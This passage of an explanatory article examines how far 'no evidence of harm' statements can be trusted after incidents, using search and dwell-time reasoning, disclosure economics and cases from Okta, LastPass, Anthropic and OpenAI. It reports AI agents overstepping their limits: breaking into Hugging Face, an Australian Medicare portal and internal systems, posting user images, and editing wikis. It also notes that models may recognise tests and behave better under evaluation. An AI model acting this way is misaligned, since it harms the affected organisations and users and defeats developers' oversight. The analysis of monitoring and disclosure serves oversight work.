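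AI reviewers are also easier to test than people. A company can run the same model, with the same instructions, on 300 planted cases overnight, and repeat the test whenever it changes the instructions. The planted cases need to be placed in transcripts as long as the real ones, because a model that spots a theft in a two-page extract may overlook it among millions of tokens. A second review by a different developer's model also helps, as does having people read some of the transcripts the AI reviewer marked harmless.

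### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Recall also limits broader claims, such as a developer's claim that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. One of its arguments is that, given the company's own assessment, severe and pervasive misalignment is unlikely to be present without Anthropic's knowledge. This is an argument from a null result, so its strength depends on whether the assessment would have found such misalignment. Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, which would lower d.

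Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's opinion of the argument in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they were not confident that the methods would have detected a higher one. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence.

These conclusions are compatible because METR agreed with Anthropic mainly on other grounds. The reviewers thought the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. In the update formula, their low posterior came mostly from a low prior, and the null result from Anthropic's assessment reduced the probability of harm only a little. The reassurance is therefore temporary, because if the next models are more capable, the prior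 will rise and the same assessment with the same d will leave a higher probability of harm.

METR also concluded that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. It based this partly on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of the report. So an outside reader relying on the public version would probably have overestimated the monitoring's recall.

METR did not measure recall. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but METR says the company made no redactions and no conclusion changed. The *Risk Report* includes a section on how Anthropic evaluates its automated monitoring. Outside reviewers would learn more by testing such an evaluation with planted cases of their own than by reading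 a description of it.

### Discoveries by outsiders

People outside a company sometimes find incidents that it has not disclosed. Their list can serve as a rough test of the company's own search, as team B's list does in the capture–recapture example. If the company's internal list already contained 6 of the 10 incidents that outsiders found, its search has a recall of about 60%.

In September 2026, a group of independent researchers called the Nightingale collective found several such incidents, Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*. A week earlier, the group had described AI agents posting messages on an obscure German wiki. It then searched the web for more traces and found a chemistry wiki, built by a high school teacher, where agents had made close to 30 edits between May and July. Agents had also exchanged more than 100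 messages on simple text-sharing sites, some of them about a task involving cancer statistics for Iowa. A public statistics page at Vanderbilt University showed that agents had requested a single address tens of thousands of times.

Later that month, the AI research organisation Transluce published the findings of Cable and colleagues, which included failed attempts to hack one US and one Canadian government website.

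The public cannot calculate OpenAI's recall from these discoveries, because outsiders can compare them only with the incidents OpenAI has disclosed, not with its internal list. Suppose outsiders find 12 incidents, 3 of which the company had already disclosed. The company may have found only those 3 and disclosed them all, or it may have found all 12 and disclosed a quarter of them. The share outsiders observe is the company's recall multiplied by the share of its finds that it discloses, and they can't work out either number from the product alone.

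A company may not publish an incident it knows about because it is still investigating, has told only the affected organisation, or considers the incident too minor. Anthropic found its fourth incident in August and published it on September 9. An outsider who discovered the same break-in in the meantime could have wrongly concluded that Anthropic had missed it.

OpenAI's case is less clear. Nolan notes that the company had acknowledged that the agents in the Hugging Face incident also targeted other sites, less seriously, but had published details only about Hugging Face. The researchers believe the newly discovered activity came from a different group of agents, which had permission to use the web. Neither OpenAI's acknowledgement nor its silence about the wikis therefore shows whether it knew about them.

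Reviewers also sometimes can't be sure whose agents were responsible. Cable and colleagues do not confidently attribute the Canadian attempts to OpenAI, although the methods resembled those used in activity they do attribute to the company. If another developer's agents were responsible, OpenAI could not have found the attempts in its own transcripts, so they would not count as misses.

The researchers traced several of the 12 websites to the same group of agents, so OpenAI could have missed all of those by overlooking a single batch of transcripts. The 12 websites therefore don't count as 12 separate tests of OpenAI's search. The researchers also found only activity that had left public traces. A company with good internal records might do better or worse at finding incidents that left none, and outside discoveries can't show which.

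An incident discovered by outsiders is much stronger evidence of a miss if the company had already said it searched for that kind of incident and found no more. If the company did know about the incident, it can show a dated internal record of it. It could also give a third party such as METR a list of the incidents it knows about before outsiders publish theirs, so that the third party can count the overlap without the company disclosing every case publicly.

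## How long harm can stay undiscovered

The Nightingale researchers found the chemistry wiki in September, up to four months after agents began editing it. People affected by an incident often expect harm to be discovered sooner, and reason that if agents had copied their data, somebody would have noticed by now. This is another argument from a null result, based on elapsed time instead of a search. Its strength depends on how likely the harm was to be discovered in that time.

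Security companies publish figures on dwell time, which is the time between an intruder's entry into a system and the discovery of the intrusion. They calculate it from the cases they investigate for clients, although the intruders in those cases are human.

### How quickly organisations find intruders

The longest series comes from Mandiant, a Google-owned security company. Its first annual report, in 2011, gave a median dwell time of 416 days, according to RSA Conference's *Under a Month! Organizations Are Detecting Threats Faster than Ever Before*. SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the median fell to 146 days by 2015 and to 10 by 2023, then rose to 11 in 2024 and 14 in 2025.

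Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) attributes the latest rise mainly to intruders who try to stay hidden, namely spies and North Korean IT workers who take jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Each group went undetected for a median of 122 days. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, adds that attackers have probably become better at evading defences.

How long an intrusion lasts also depends on who notices it. The 2024 medians in this table come from Google Cloud, and the shares come from Mandiant.

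| Who alerted the victim | Share of cases, 2024 | Share of cases, 2025 | Median dwell time, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own staff or tools | 43% | 52% | 10 days |
| An outsider | 43% | 34% | 26 days |
| The attacker | 14% | 14% | 5 days |

CSO Online's *Faster attacks and ‘recovery denial’ ransomware reshape threat landscape* (2026) reports that in 2025 the median time to discovery was 9 days for intrusions that victims found themselves and 25 days for those that outsiders reported. Both medians were a day shorter than in 2024, but the overall median rose by three days. This can happen because the overall median also depends on how discovery times are spread within each group. Mandiant found slightly fewer intrusions discovered within a week and more that lasted between one week and six months.

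Other companies report shorter times. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) covers 661 cases from November 2024 to October 2025, with a median of three days. The median was two days in networks that Sophos already monitored and five days among organisations that called Sophos in to respond to an incident. For the second group, it was six days when the attack did not involve ransomware, which is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The security company Palo Alto Networks reported a fall from 26.5 days in 2021 to 7 in 2024, according to Black Hat Middle East and Africa's *Detection at dusk*.

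Differences between the clients probably explain much of the gap between 3 days and 14. In the Sophos data, 69% of cases came from monitored networks, so the median mostly describes organisations that pay somebody to watch for intruders. Also, 84% of the organisations had fewer than 1,000 employees, and spies are probably less interested in small companies. Someone who cites "the industry average" for discovery in an absence statement could therefore use either figure.

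Neither median shows how long the longest cases last. Intruders who used BRICKSTORM, a program that gives hidden access to a network, stayed for an average of 393 days in Mandiant's cases. Victims who kept their logs for the usual 90 days could not determine how the intruders had got in. *Key findings from the 2026 Public Sector M-Trends report and beyond* (Tomlinson and Valerio, 2026) mentions state spies who remained undetected for more than five years.

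### Why the medians are too short

Security companies can measure only the intrusions that somebody discovered. Suppose there are 100 intrusions, and 40 are never discovered. Of the other 60, half are discovered within 14 days, half of the remainder in the next 14 days, and so on. A company that investigated all 60 would report a median dwell time of 14 days, but it would take 36 days for 50 of the 100 intrusions to be discovered. If 60 of the 100 were never discovered, the number discovered would never reach 50, and the company could still report a median of 14 days.

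This makes trends hard to interpret too. Bisson (2018) reported that Mandiant's median for Europe, the Middle East and Africa had risen from 106 to 175 days. Stuart McKenzie, a Mandiant vice president, said investigators had uncovered more intrusions that were several hundred days old, which was good but raised the median. Some of the 2025 rise may have the same cause. The median can also fall because the best-hidden intruders become impossible to find and drop out of the data.

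Ransom demands shorten the figures further, because criminals who want a payment have to reveal themselves. In 2025 the attacker alerted the victim in 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases. When the overall median fell from 16 days in 2022 to 10 in 2023, Google Cloud named ransomware as one of the factors in the drop. If a company learns of an intrusion from a ransom note on the fifth day, that doesn't show it could find an intruder who stays quiet.

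Dwell time also ends when someone discovers the intrusion, which may be well before anyone discovers what the intruder did. In the Sophos cases, data theft happened a little over three days after the attack began and less than two hours before anyone detected the attack. So even a victim that noticed the attack quickly was usually too late to prevent the theft, and still had to find out that it had happened. Sophos confirmed theft in about 50% of its ransomware cases and considered it possible in another 4%, where investigators often lacked the firewall logs they needed.

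After an AI incident becomes public, people want to know whether their data left the system. For them, the relevant interval is the time from the theft to its first visible sign, not the dwell time. Sophos found that in nearly half of ransomware cases with confirmed theft, the data appeared publicly within 19.5 days. Ransomware groups have an unusually strong reason to reveal a theft, because they threaten to publish the data in order to get paid. Even so, about half of the victims had seen no leak by then, though some of them may have paid to prevent one.

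If a customer starts with a 0.30 probability that such a group took the data, 19.5 days without a leak lowers it only to about 0.18. Other thieves reveal even less about what they took. Sophos could not attribute 84% of its data-theft cases to any known group, and its investigators often saw intruders take what they wanted and leave without contacting the victim.

### What a quiet period is worth

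Let S(t) be the probability that harm is still undiscovered t days after it occurred. Waiting for t days then works like a search with a detection probability of 1 − S(t), and the update formula becomes:

posterior = p × S(t) / (p × S(t) + 1 − p)

Suppose a reader starts with p = 0.30. The reader thinks that 40% of harms like this one never surface, and that the rest surface with a half-life of 14 days, as in the example of the 100 intrusions. Then:

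S(t) = 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5^(t/14)

After 60 days, S(t) is 0.43, so the numerator is 0.30 × 0.43 = 0.129 and the posterior is 0.129/0.829, or about 0.16. However long the reader waits, S(t) won't fall below 0.4, and the posterior won't fall below about 0.15.

The result of this calculation depends most on the share of harms that never surface, as a comparison of three values shows. Every column uses a half-life of 14 days.

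| Days without bad news | 10% never surface | 40% never surface | 80% never surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 14 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| 28 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| 60 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| No limit | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.26 |

If Mandiant's 14-day median dwell time applies and all harm eventually surfaces, the probability that harm occurred is 0.02 when none has been found after 60 days. If 80% of harms never surface, that probability is 0.26. Dwell-time data cannot show what share of harms never surface, because the data leave those cases out.

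The half-life mainly affects how long a reader has to wait. If it is 122 days, the median for spies and North Korean IT workers, and 40% of harms never surface, then 60 days without a discovery lower the probability of harm from 0.30 to 0.26. The probability takes about a year to fall to 0.17.

A reader can combine a quiet period with a search in the same way as two searches, by multiplying their miss rates if they are independent. An investigation with d = 0.5 followed by 60 quiet days would miss 0.5 × 0.43, or about 22%, of harms, so finding nothing in either lowers the probability of harm from 0.30 to about 0.08.

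A null result and a quiet period are often not independent evidence, because harm that leaves few traces for investigators may also be hard for anyone else to notice. Suppose the investigators would find 70% of the harms that eventually surface but only 20% of those that never do. Their overall d is still 0.5. But after a null result and 60 quiet days, the probability of harm is 0.12, compared with 0.08 if the two were independent, and almost all of that 0.12 is for harm that never surfaces. The reader would then learn little from waiting longer and more from a different kind of search.

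Counting the same lack of complaints twice would also be a mistake. For example, if a company says that no customer has complained since July, that statement and the two months without complaints are one piece of evidence.

### Whether these figures apply to AI agents

The dwell-time data for 2025 contain very little about AI agents. Sophos verified only one use of generative AI by an attacker that year, a fake video, and Mandiant concluded that the great majority of successful intrusions still came from human and systemic failures. Applying the dwell times to agents therefore means extrapolating from intrusions by people.

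Agents work faster than people. *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) describes an attack on an Argentine healthcare organisation that CrowdStrike traced. An agent changed tactics 29 seconds after the network's defences blocked its first attempt, and it had extracted five protected passwords from a central server 17 minutes later. CrowdStrike is moving away from its own measure of attackers' speed, breakout time, which is how long an intruder takes to get from the first machine to another. OpenAI reports that agents at Hugging Face went from running code in one isolated workspace to controlling parts of several server clusters in under 13 hours.

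This speed makes defenders less likely to stop the harm, since an agent can finish long before even a median dwell time of three days has passed. Its effect on later discovery is less clear. Sophos suggests that attackers in a hurry may leave more signs of their activity than they want to, which would help defenders. But CrowdStrike could study the Argentine attack and three others because the attackers had left their agents' tools in folders that anyone could open. That sample leaves out more careful attackers who use agents, just as the dwell-time data leave out undiscovered intrusions.

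Those attackers were also people using agents as tools, and they took credentials and medical records from at least one organisation. In the 2026 incidents at AI developers, the agents were mostly trying to complete a task. An agent that copies a dataset because it might contain a test answer has no reason to demand a ransom or sell the data, and it may never use them again once the task ends. Victims therefore get no announcement from the attacker, which is how 14% of the intrusions and 44% of the ransomware cases in Mandiant's data came to light. Outsiders also have less to notice, because nobody offers the data for sale or threatens to publish them. If this raises the share of harms that never surface from 40% to 80%, waiting can lower the probability of harm only from 0.30 to 0.26.

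Agents can accidentally leave public traces, as they did when they moved private Hugging Face data into public datasets. The harm can also surface later if someone else finds what they left there. Neither is reliable enough to support a reassuring statement.

The North Korean IT workers may be the closest human comparison for an agent that a company runs on its own systems. Both have legitimate access and do real work, so their activity looks normal. The workers' median time undetected was nearly nine times the overall median. The comparison is rough because the workers deliberately hide who they are, while an agent may have nothing to hide or may draw attention by making thousands of failed requests.

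Developers may have a complete transcript of what the agent did, which is a large advantage over the victims of human attackers. But they can't discover harm from the transcript until someone reads it, so discovery depends more on when the transcript is reviewed than on how many days have passed.

For example, suppose outside signals would reveal 10% of harms in the first 60 days, and on day 60 the developer reviews the transcripts and recognises 80% of the harms still undiscovered. Just before the review, the probability of harm has fallen from 0.30 to 0.28. Just after a review that finds nothing, it is 0.07. S(t) is therefore nearly flat for two months and then drops in a single day. If no harm has come to light by day 60, that is weak evidence of safety before the review and fairly strong evidence after it, provided the developer would have told people about anything it found.

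### Delays in two 2026 cases

Two incidents involving OpenAI's agents show how much discovery times can differ. In the first, an agent researching public spending on medicine gained unauthorised access to an Australian Medicare statistics portal. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) gives the dates for that incident, and OpenAI's technical report gives them for the second, the Hugging Face incident.

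| Step | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Agents gained unauthorised access | June | July 11, after related activity from July 8 |
| OpenAI noticed a problem that led it to the incident | August | July 19 |
| OpenAI connected its agents with the affected organisation | August | July 20 |
| OpenAI told the affected organisation | September 10 | July 20 |
| The public learned of the incident | September 24 | July 16, from Hugging Face |
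| The public learned whose agents were involved | September 24 | July 21 |
| Time from access to public disclosure | 86 to 115 days | 5 days |

The Hugging Face incident became public quickly because the victim noticed it on its own. In the Medicare case, OpenAI learned of the access only while reviewing what it called "misaligned model activity". Without that review, the access might have remained unknown, since the agent was looking for statistics and nothing it did afterwards was likely to draw attention to the portal. Ax Sharma of the security company Manifold Security told Coker that the biggest lesson was how long both OpenAI and the Australian government had taken to detect the access.

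Telling the victim also took time. OpenAI sent its notice to a general government mailbox, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre received a report of it five days later, on September 15. *Rogue OpenAI agent targeted Australian government site* (Jones, 2026) reports that the agency in charge of the portal had informed the prime minister's office by that date.

Hugging Face needed different records to detect the intrusion than to identify its source. When OpenAI's staff contacted Hugging Face about the credentials in the agents' stored files, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account in its own investigation. Each company had only part of the evidence until they compared their findings on July 20.

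The table dates OpenAI's discovery from the alert that led to the answer, but there were earlier signs. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 26, agents broke into Artifactory, the internal store they were supposed to fetch software from. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and staff traced the activity to a test run but decided they did not need to stop it. After the store failed late on July 4, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it.

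The dwell time of that break-in is therefore either one day or nine, depending on whether discovery means the first alert or when somebody understood what had happened. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI accepts that some of them could have led to an earlier response. The June alert came two weeks before agents entered Hugging Face's systems. The formula should use the later date, because harm remains undiscovered when staff misread an alert. Estimating S(t) from the dates of first alerts would make silence seem more reassuring than it is.

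Two cases are far too few to estimate a half-life for agents, and both are cases that somebody found. They do show that readers should allow for the time between discovery and publication. On September 1, someone who relied on the Medicare portal could have taken at least two months of silence as a good sign, although OpenAI already knew about the access. If an organisation typically takes 30 days to publish what it finds, 60 days of public silence is only as reassuring as 30 days without a discovery. In the example with a 14-day half-life and 40% of harms never surfacing, allowing for that delay raises the probability of harm after 60 days of silence from 0.16 to about 0.19.

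## What the speaker's incentives and past corrections add

The update formula describes a search, but readers see only a statement about one. Somebody at the organisation chose the statement's scope, wording and timing, and probably wanted it to reassure people. As before, numbers in the worked examples are illustrative unless sourced.

### When the speaker chooses the words

A search that finds the harm cannot produce a null result, but a company that has found harm can still publish something reassuring. Let h be the probability that it does so, given that its search found the harm. A reader who sees the statement should then use a lower detection probability:

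effective d = d × (1 − h)

With d = 0.9 and h = 0.2, the effective d is 0.72, and a reader who starts with a 0.30 probability of harm ends at 0.11 instead of 0.04. Even a perfect search would lower this only to 0.08.

A company can have a high h without lying, because it can reassure people with true statements. In October 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined the communications company Avaya over its account of an intrusion. Avaya had told investors that the intruder accessed a limited number of its email messages. According to the SEC, Avaya already knew that the intruder had also accessed at least 145 files in its cloud storage.

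A company can also narrow the scope of its statement. If it investigated five harms, it can announce only the two for which it found nothing. Hugging Face avoided this on July 16 by saying that the question of customer data was still open.

The company also chooses when to make the statement. Suppose its search has a d of 0.2 after one week and 0.8 after two months. "We have found no evidence of harm" may be true both times, but it lowers the probability of harm from 0.30 to 0.26 after one week and to 0.08 after two months. Companies are under the most pressure to say something in the first week. A reader should therefore check whether the company has repeated the statement since, and be a little suspicious if it has published other updates without repeating it.

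### The disclosure argument

Many absence statements leave out what the organisation searched. Two economics papers from 1981 suggest that readers should assume the worst about such an omission: Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*. Both consider a seller who knows a product's quality and buyers who don't. The seller may stay silent but cannot lie, for example because buyers can check any claim.

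The same argument applies to searches. Imagine four companies whose searches have a d of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Each can prove its d at no cost, and each wants readers to believe its d is high. Readers assume that a silent company has the average d of all silent companies.

| Companies still silent | d that readers assume | Who gains by speaking |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.475 | 0.9 and 0.6 |
| 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.3 |
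| 0.1 | 0.10 | Nobody |

When the companies with better searches describe them, the average quality of the undescribed searches falls, which gives the next company a reason to describe its own. In the end only the company with the worst search stays silent, and readers know it. They should then treat any undescribed search as having a d of 0.1, so a null result would lower the probability of harm only from 0.30 to 0.28.

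The argument weakens if disclosure is costly, as Robert Verrecchia showed in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983). Suppose describing the search hurts each company as much as a 0.3 drop in readers' estimate of its d. The company with 0.9 still speaks. The company with 0.6 would net 0.3 by speaking, so it does slightly better by staying silent with the other two, because readers would then assume the average of the three, 0.33. Readers who assumed 0.1 would underestimate d for every silent company except the worst.

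The inference from silence also weakens if the speaker may not know d. Ronald Dye made this point in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). If half of all companies have not yet worked out their d, the companies with 0.3 and 0.1 can stay silent and be mistaken for them. Silence then implies a d of about 0.38, provided the companies that don't know have searches as good as the others on average. A reader who started with a 0.30 probability of harm would end at 0.21.

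Two further conditions matter for AI incidents. The first is that outsiders can check what a company says. They can rarely check a claim about d, so a company with a poor search could assert a high figure. Specific facts, such as the number of transcripts read or the result of a seeded test, are harder to invent and easier for a third party to verify. The second condition is that readers are suspicious enough to punish silence, and often they aren't. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin ran an experiment in which one player saw a number and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing, and the other player had to guess it. Players tended to hide low numbers, and those who received no message guessed too high on average. Companies with weak searches may therefore benefit from not describing them.

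### Innocent reasons to leave out the search

The most obvious innocent reason for not describing a search is that the inquiry is unfinished, which fits Dye's case. In the first days, investigators may not know which logs exist or how much of the activity they cover. This excuse gets weaker with time. A company may be too busy to describe its search in the first week, but by the time it announces that the investigation is complete, it must know what it examined.

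In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods found that lawyers who direct breach investigations often discourage forensic firms from putting findings in writing, since people suing the company might obtain the document. Such advice gives careful and careless companies alike a reason to disclose less. Two people familiar with OpenAI's inquiry described it as locked down and shaped by company lawyers, according to *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. That could reflect either an effort to hide bad news or ordinary legal caution, so it should change a reader's estimate only slightly.

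Security can also justify withholding some details. If a company listed every log its investigators searched, the next intruder could work out which systems keep none. But an intruder gains little from learning which dates the investigators covered or how many records they read, so security is a poor explanation for leaving out facts like these. Anthropic published the number of test runs in its July review without any obvious risk.

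### Okta and LastPass

Okta, which provides login services to other companies, disclosed on October 20, 2023 that an intruder had used a stolen credential to enter its customer support system. On November 3 it reported that the intruder had accessed files belonging to 134 customers, fewer than 1% of the total. On November 29 it said the intruder had also downloaded a report with the names and email addresses of all the system's users. The system served nearly all of Okta's customers, apart from some in separate government environments.

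The later finding concerned the same intrusion and came from records Okta already had. Investigators had recreated the reports that the intruder ran. When they checked again, they noticed that one of the intruder's files was larger than their copy, because they had applied a filter that the intruder had not used. In the terms used earlier, the record existed, and Okta's staff had kept and examined it, but they did not recognise what it showed.

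Okta had made a similar mistake earlier. For 14 days, its staff looked for suspicious downloads and found none, because the intruder had opened files through a different menu, which produced a different kind of log entry. They found the entries after a customer, the security company BeyondTrust, gave them a suspicious internet address. During those two weeks, Okta could have truthfully reported no evidence of suspicious downloads.

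The correction added many people to the count but changed the severity of the breach less. For 99.6% of the people in the report, the only contact details were a name and an email address, which are useful for phishing. Some of the stolen files belonging to the 134 customers contained session tokens, which can let an intruder into an account without a password. The intruder used such tokens against five of those customers.

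LastPass, a password manager, had a worse reversal in 2022. On August 25 it announced that an intruder had taken source code and technical information from its development environment, but said it had seen no evidence of access to customer data or encrypted password vaults. On September 15, after an investigation with Mandiant, it repeated the assurance and said the intruder had been active for four days. On November 30 it disclosed that someone had used information from the August theft to reach customer information in a cloud storage service. On December 22, 119 days after the first announcement, it said the intruder had copied a backup of customers' vaults, which contained encrypted passwords and unencrypted website addresses.

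According to a timeline LastPass published later, the intruder moved on to the cloud storage in August and copied vault backups between September 8 and September 22. So the theft was under way when the company issued its second assurance.

LastPass counts this as a second incident, and its September statement referred only to the first. On that reading the statement was true, but the two intrusions were connected, and most customers wanted to know whether their passwords were safe from any intrusion. The search of the development environment may have been excellent, but it had a d of zero for the use of stolen information in a different system, a kind of harm somebody should consider whenever an intruder has taken credentials or technical secrets.

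### OpenAI's statements from July to October 2026

OpenAI's account also grew over time, though mostly in a different way from Okta's. The company added new incidents without withdrawing what it had said about the old one.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI said | What the statement covered |
|---|---|---|
| July 28 | It had found no other activity as severe or as large as the Hugging Face attack | Its review so far |
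| August 26 | There was no impact on its customers' data | The July attack |
| September 25 | Agents had posted 53 user images to image-hosting sites | Training and evaluation runs |
| By September 26 | It had notified more than 100 organisations | Unauthorised agent activity in general |
| October 2 | Agents had accessed non-public data on an Australian state website in June | One website |

The August report limits its assurance to "this activity", meaning the attack on Hugging Face and on OpenAI's own research infrastructure. The 53 images seem to come from something else. OpenAI posts its findings on the page *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) summarises the page's September 25 update, in which the company reported that agents in the research environment had sent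 training and evaluation data to outside services and that the vast majority of the data did not come from users. The images were posted as links that the hosting sites did not list publicly.

The two statements are therefore compatible as OpenAI worded them. But the company declined to tell Reuters when the agents had posted the images. *OpenAI says its AI agents posted user images online in error* (2026), an AFP report carried by Geo News, says only that they did so before OpenAI strengthened the security of its research environment in August. Outsiders cannot rule out that an agent posted one of the images during the July attack, which would make the August assurance wrong.

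The phrase "customer data" is also ambiguous. *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that the images came from ChatGPT users who had not opted out of letting OpenAI train on their data. OpenAI says it had passed the data through a privacy filter and could no longer link an image to an account. It would not say whether any of the images showed identifiable people. A company could argue that such images are training data and no longer customer data, though the people who uploaded them would probably disagree.

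The August assurance should have meant very little to someone wondering whether OpenAI's agents had exposed any user data that year. Suppose any such exposure had a 10% chance of being part of the July attack, where OpenAI would have found it 95% of the time. Then d for this wider question is only 0.1 × 0.95, or about 0.10, and a prior of 0.30 falls to 0.28. The images were bad news for a reader who had applied the assurance to everything OpenAI's agents did, but that reader had been too confident to begin with.

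Mills also reports OpenAI's assurance that it excludes business customers' data from training by default. This is a claim that the affected system held nothing to expose, and it lowers the chance that the material sent out included business data, but it doesn't cover other routes. Conrad Stosz of Transluce pointed out to Mills that a business user could give an agent access to sensitive information, which the agent could then reveal.

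OpenAI's claim about severity has lasted longer. In September a spokesperson told ITPro that the Hugging Face incident remained the most serious to date (*OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*). Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026), quoting Reuters, gives the same position at the start of October, more than two months after OpenAI first took it. OpenAI itself decided what counts as severe, but none of the incidents made public in that period involved a comparable takeover of another company's servers.

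The spokesperson also said that OpenAI was prioritising cases by the type and severity of their impact on others. If this works, d is higher for severe incidents than for minor ones at every stage of the review. It might be 0.7 for another attack like the one on Hugging Face and 0.2 for a few unwanted posts on a website. Minor incidents would then keep turning up for months while the claim about severe ones held, which is roughly what happened. But reviewers have to guess how serious a case is before reading it closely, so a severe incident that looks routine could wait a long time.

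The number of organisations notified is easy to misread. On September 25, OpenAI said it had notified dozens of third parties. A week later, Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) carried Reuters' report of more than 100. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) notes that the higher figure covers notices sent by September 26, so the two figures don't show a week of growth. The higher figure is not a count of break-in victims either, because OpenAI also notifies organisations when its models may have got past a security control or have left unwanted posts.

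The review covers about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of records. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), citing the Guardian, puts the cost at more than $500,000 a day. This suggests that OpenAI is taking the search seriously, but in search theory spending measures only effort. Readers would also need to know how much of the 50 petabytes the reviewers have examined and how well they recognise harm in it.

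OpenAI is working backward month by month from July, so by October it was more likely to have found an incident from June than one from January. The June access to the Australian state website fits this order. OpenAI discovered it on September 29, four days after disclosing that agents had posted the user images. The agents had reached historical bushfire data held by the New South Wales government, so this activity was separate from the Medicare access and the Hugging Face attack. If OpenAI named the earliest month it had finished reviewing, readers could tell which of its "no evidence" statements cover records it has not yet searched.

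OpenAI did not publish everything it knew, either. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that on September 5 the company acknowledged not disclosing its agents' activity on the German wiki, where outside researchers had found roughly 17,000 posts. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers saw signs that OpenAI employees had probably learned of the activity and shut the agents down. If so, OpenAI found the activity but did not tell the public, so the problem was in h rather than d. On September 16, OpenAI published a framework that promises disclosure "even when significance is uncertain". A company that follows such a rule has a lower h, so its later silences are more reassuring.

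OpenAI's August report makes the company somewhat more credible. It describes episodes in May in which agents used publicly exposed Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI had no evidence connecting these episodes to the July attack and could have left them out of a report on that attack. OpenAI also admits that staff could have responded earlier to some warning signs. A speaker who volunteers unflattering facts is less likely to be hiding others, although a company may also volunteer facts that it expects outsiders to find.

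### Assurances that held and harm that shrank

Parts of a company's statement can hold up even when it has to correct the rest. In October 2023, Okta said that the intruder had not affected its main login service or the separate support system of Auth0, a company it had bought. It stood by both claims in November, when it raised its count of the people whose contact details the intruder had taken. Both claims relied on the systems being separate, so Okta's mistakes in reading the support system's logs did not undermine them.

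First accounts sometimes make the harm look larger than it was. In an earlier incident at Okta, in January 2022, intruders took over the computer of a contractor's support engineer. That March, Okta said that they might have affected up to 366 customers. In April, after an outside forensic investigation, it reported that the intruders had controlled the computer for 25 minutes and had accessed two customers' accounts. The software company SolarWinds announced in December 2020 that up to 18,000 customers might have installed an update to which spies had added malicious code. In May 2021 it estimated that the spies had used the code to break into fewer than 100 of those customers.

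Both companies' first figures were upper limits, so neither company was wrong. A cautious organisation that has not finished searching should report how many people the harm could have reached, and both did. Okta's customers still criticised it for taking two months to tell them, and most people remember the larger number. A company that expects this reaction may prefer to say "no evidence" first and expand its account later, although that is less useful to the people affected.

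Speakers outside the company have incentives too. A security firm gains publicity by finding a serious breach, and an intruder who wants a ransom gains by exaggerating what was taken. As with the company, readers should ask how likely each speaker would be to make the claim if it were false.

### How often organisations widen a first statement

The Okta and LastPass incidents are well known because the companies' first accounts changed. The press rarely reports that last year's assurance is still true, so a list of remembered reversals doesn't show how often such assurances fail. Suppose that organisations say 1,000 times that they have found no evidence of harm, and later have to revise 70 of those statements to report a wider impact. If the press covers 80% of the reversals and revisits 2% of the statements that held, readers will see 56 stories about reversals and roughly 19 about statements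 that held. They might conclude that three-quarters of such statements fail, when the true figure is 7%.

Official filings make it possible to estimate what share of companies updated their first report of an incident. Since December 2023, US public companies have had to report material cyber incidents to the SEC and amend the report when important missing information becomes available. The law firm Paul Hastings counted 75 disclosures from 48 companies in roughly the first year. Each company filed at least once, so at most 27 filings were follow-ups, and at most 27 companies (56%) filed more than once. That 56% is only an upper limit on the share that revised their accounts for the worse, because many follow-ups add detail or report that the damage was small.

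The US health department's public breach portal lists breaches of health records that affect at least 500 people, and organisations can revise their counts. Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims, reported a breach in July 2024 with a count of 500. The count rose to 100 million that October and to about 190 million the following January. This is the most dramatic revision but a poor example of a failed assurance, because the 500 was a placeholder that met a deadline before the company had finished counting. Nobody who knew the portal would have taken it as reassurance. A researcher measuring revisions would have to remove such entries, and would also need saved copies of older versions because the portal shows only the current count.

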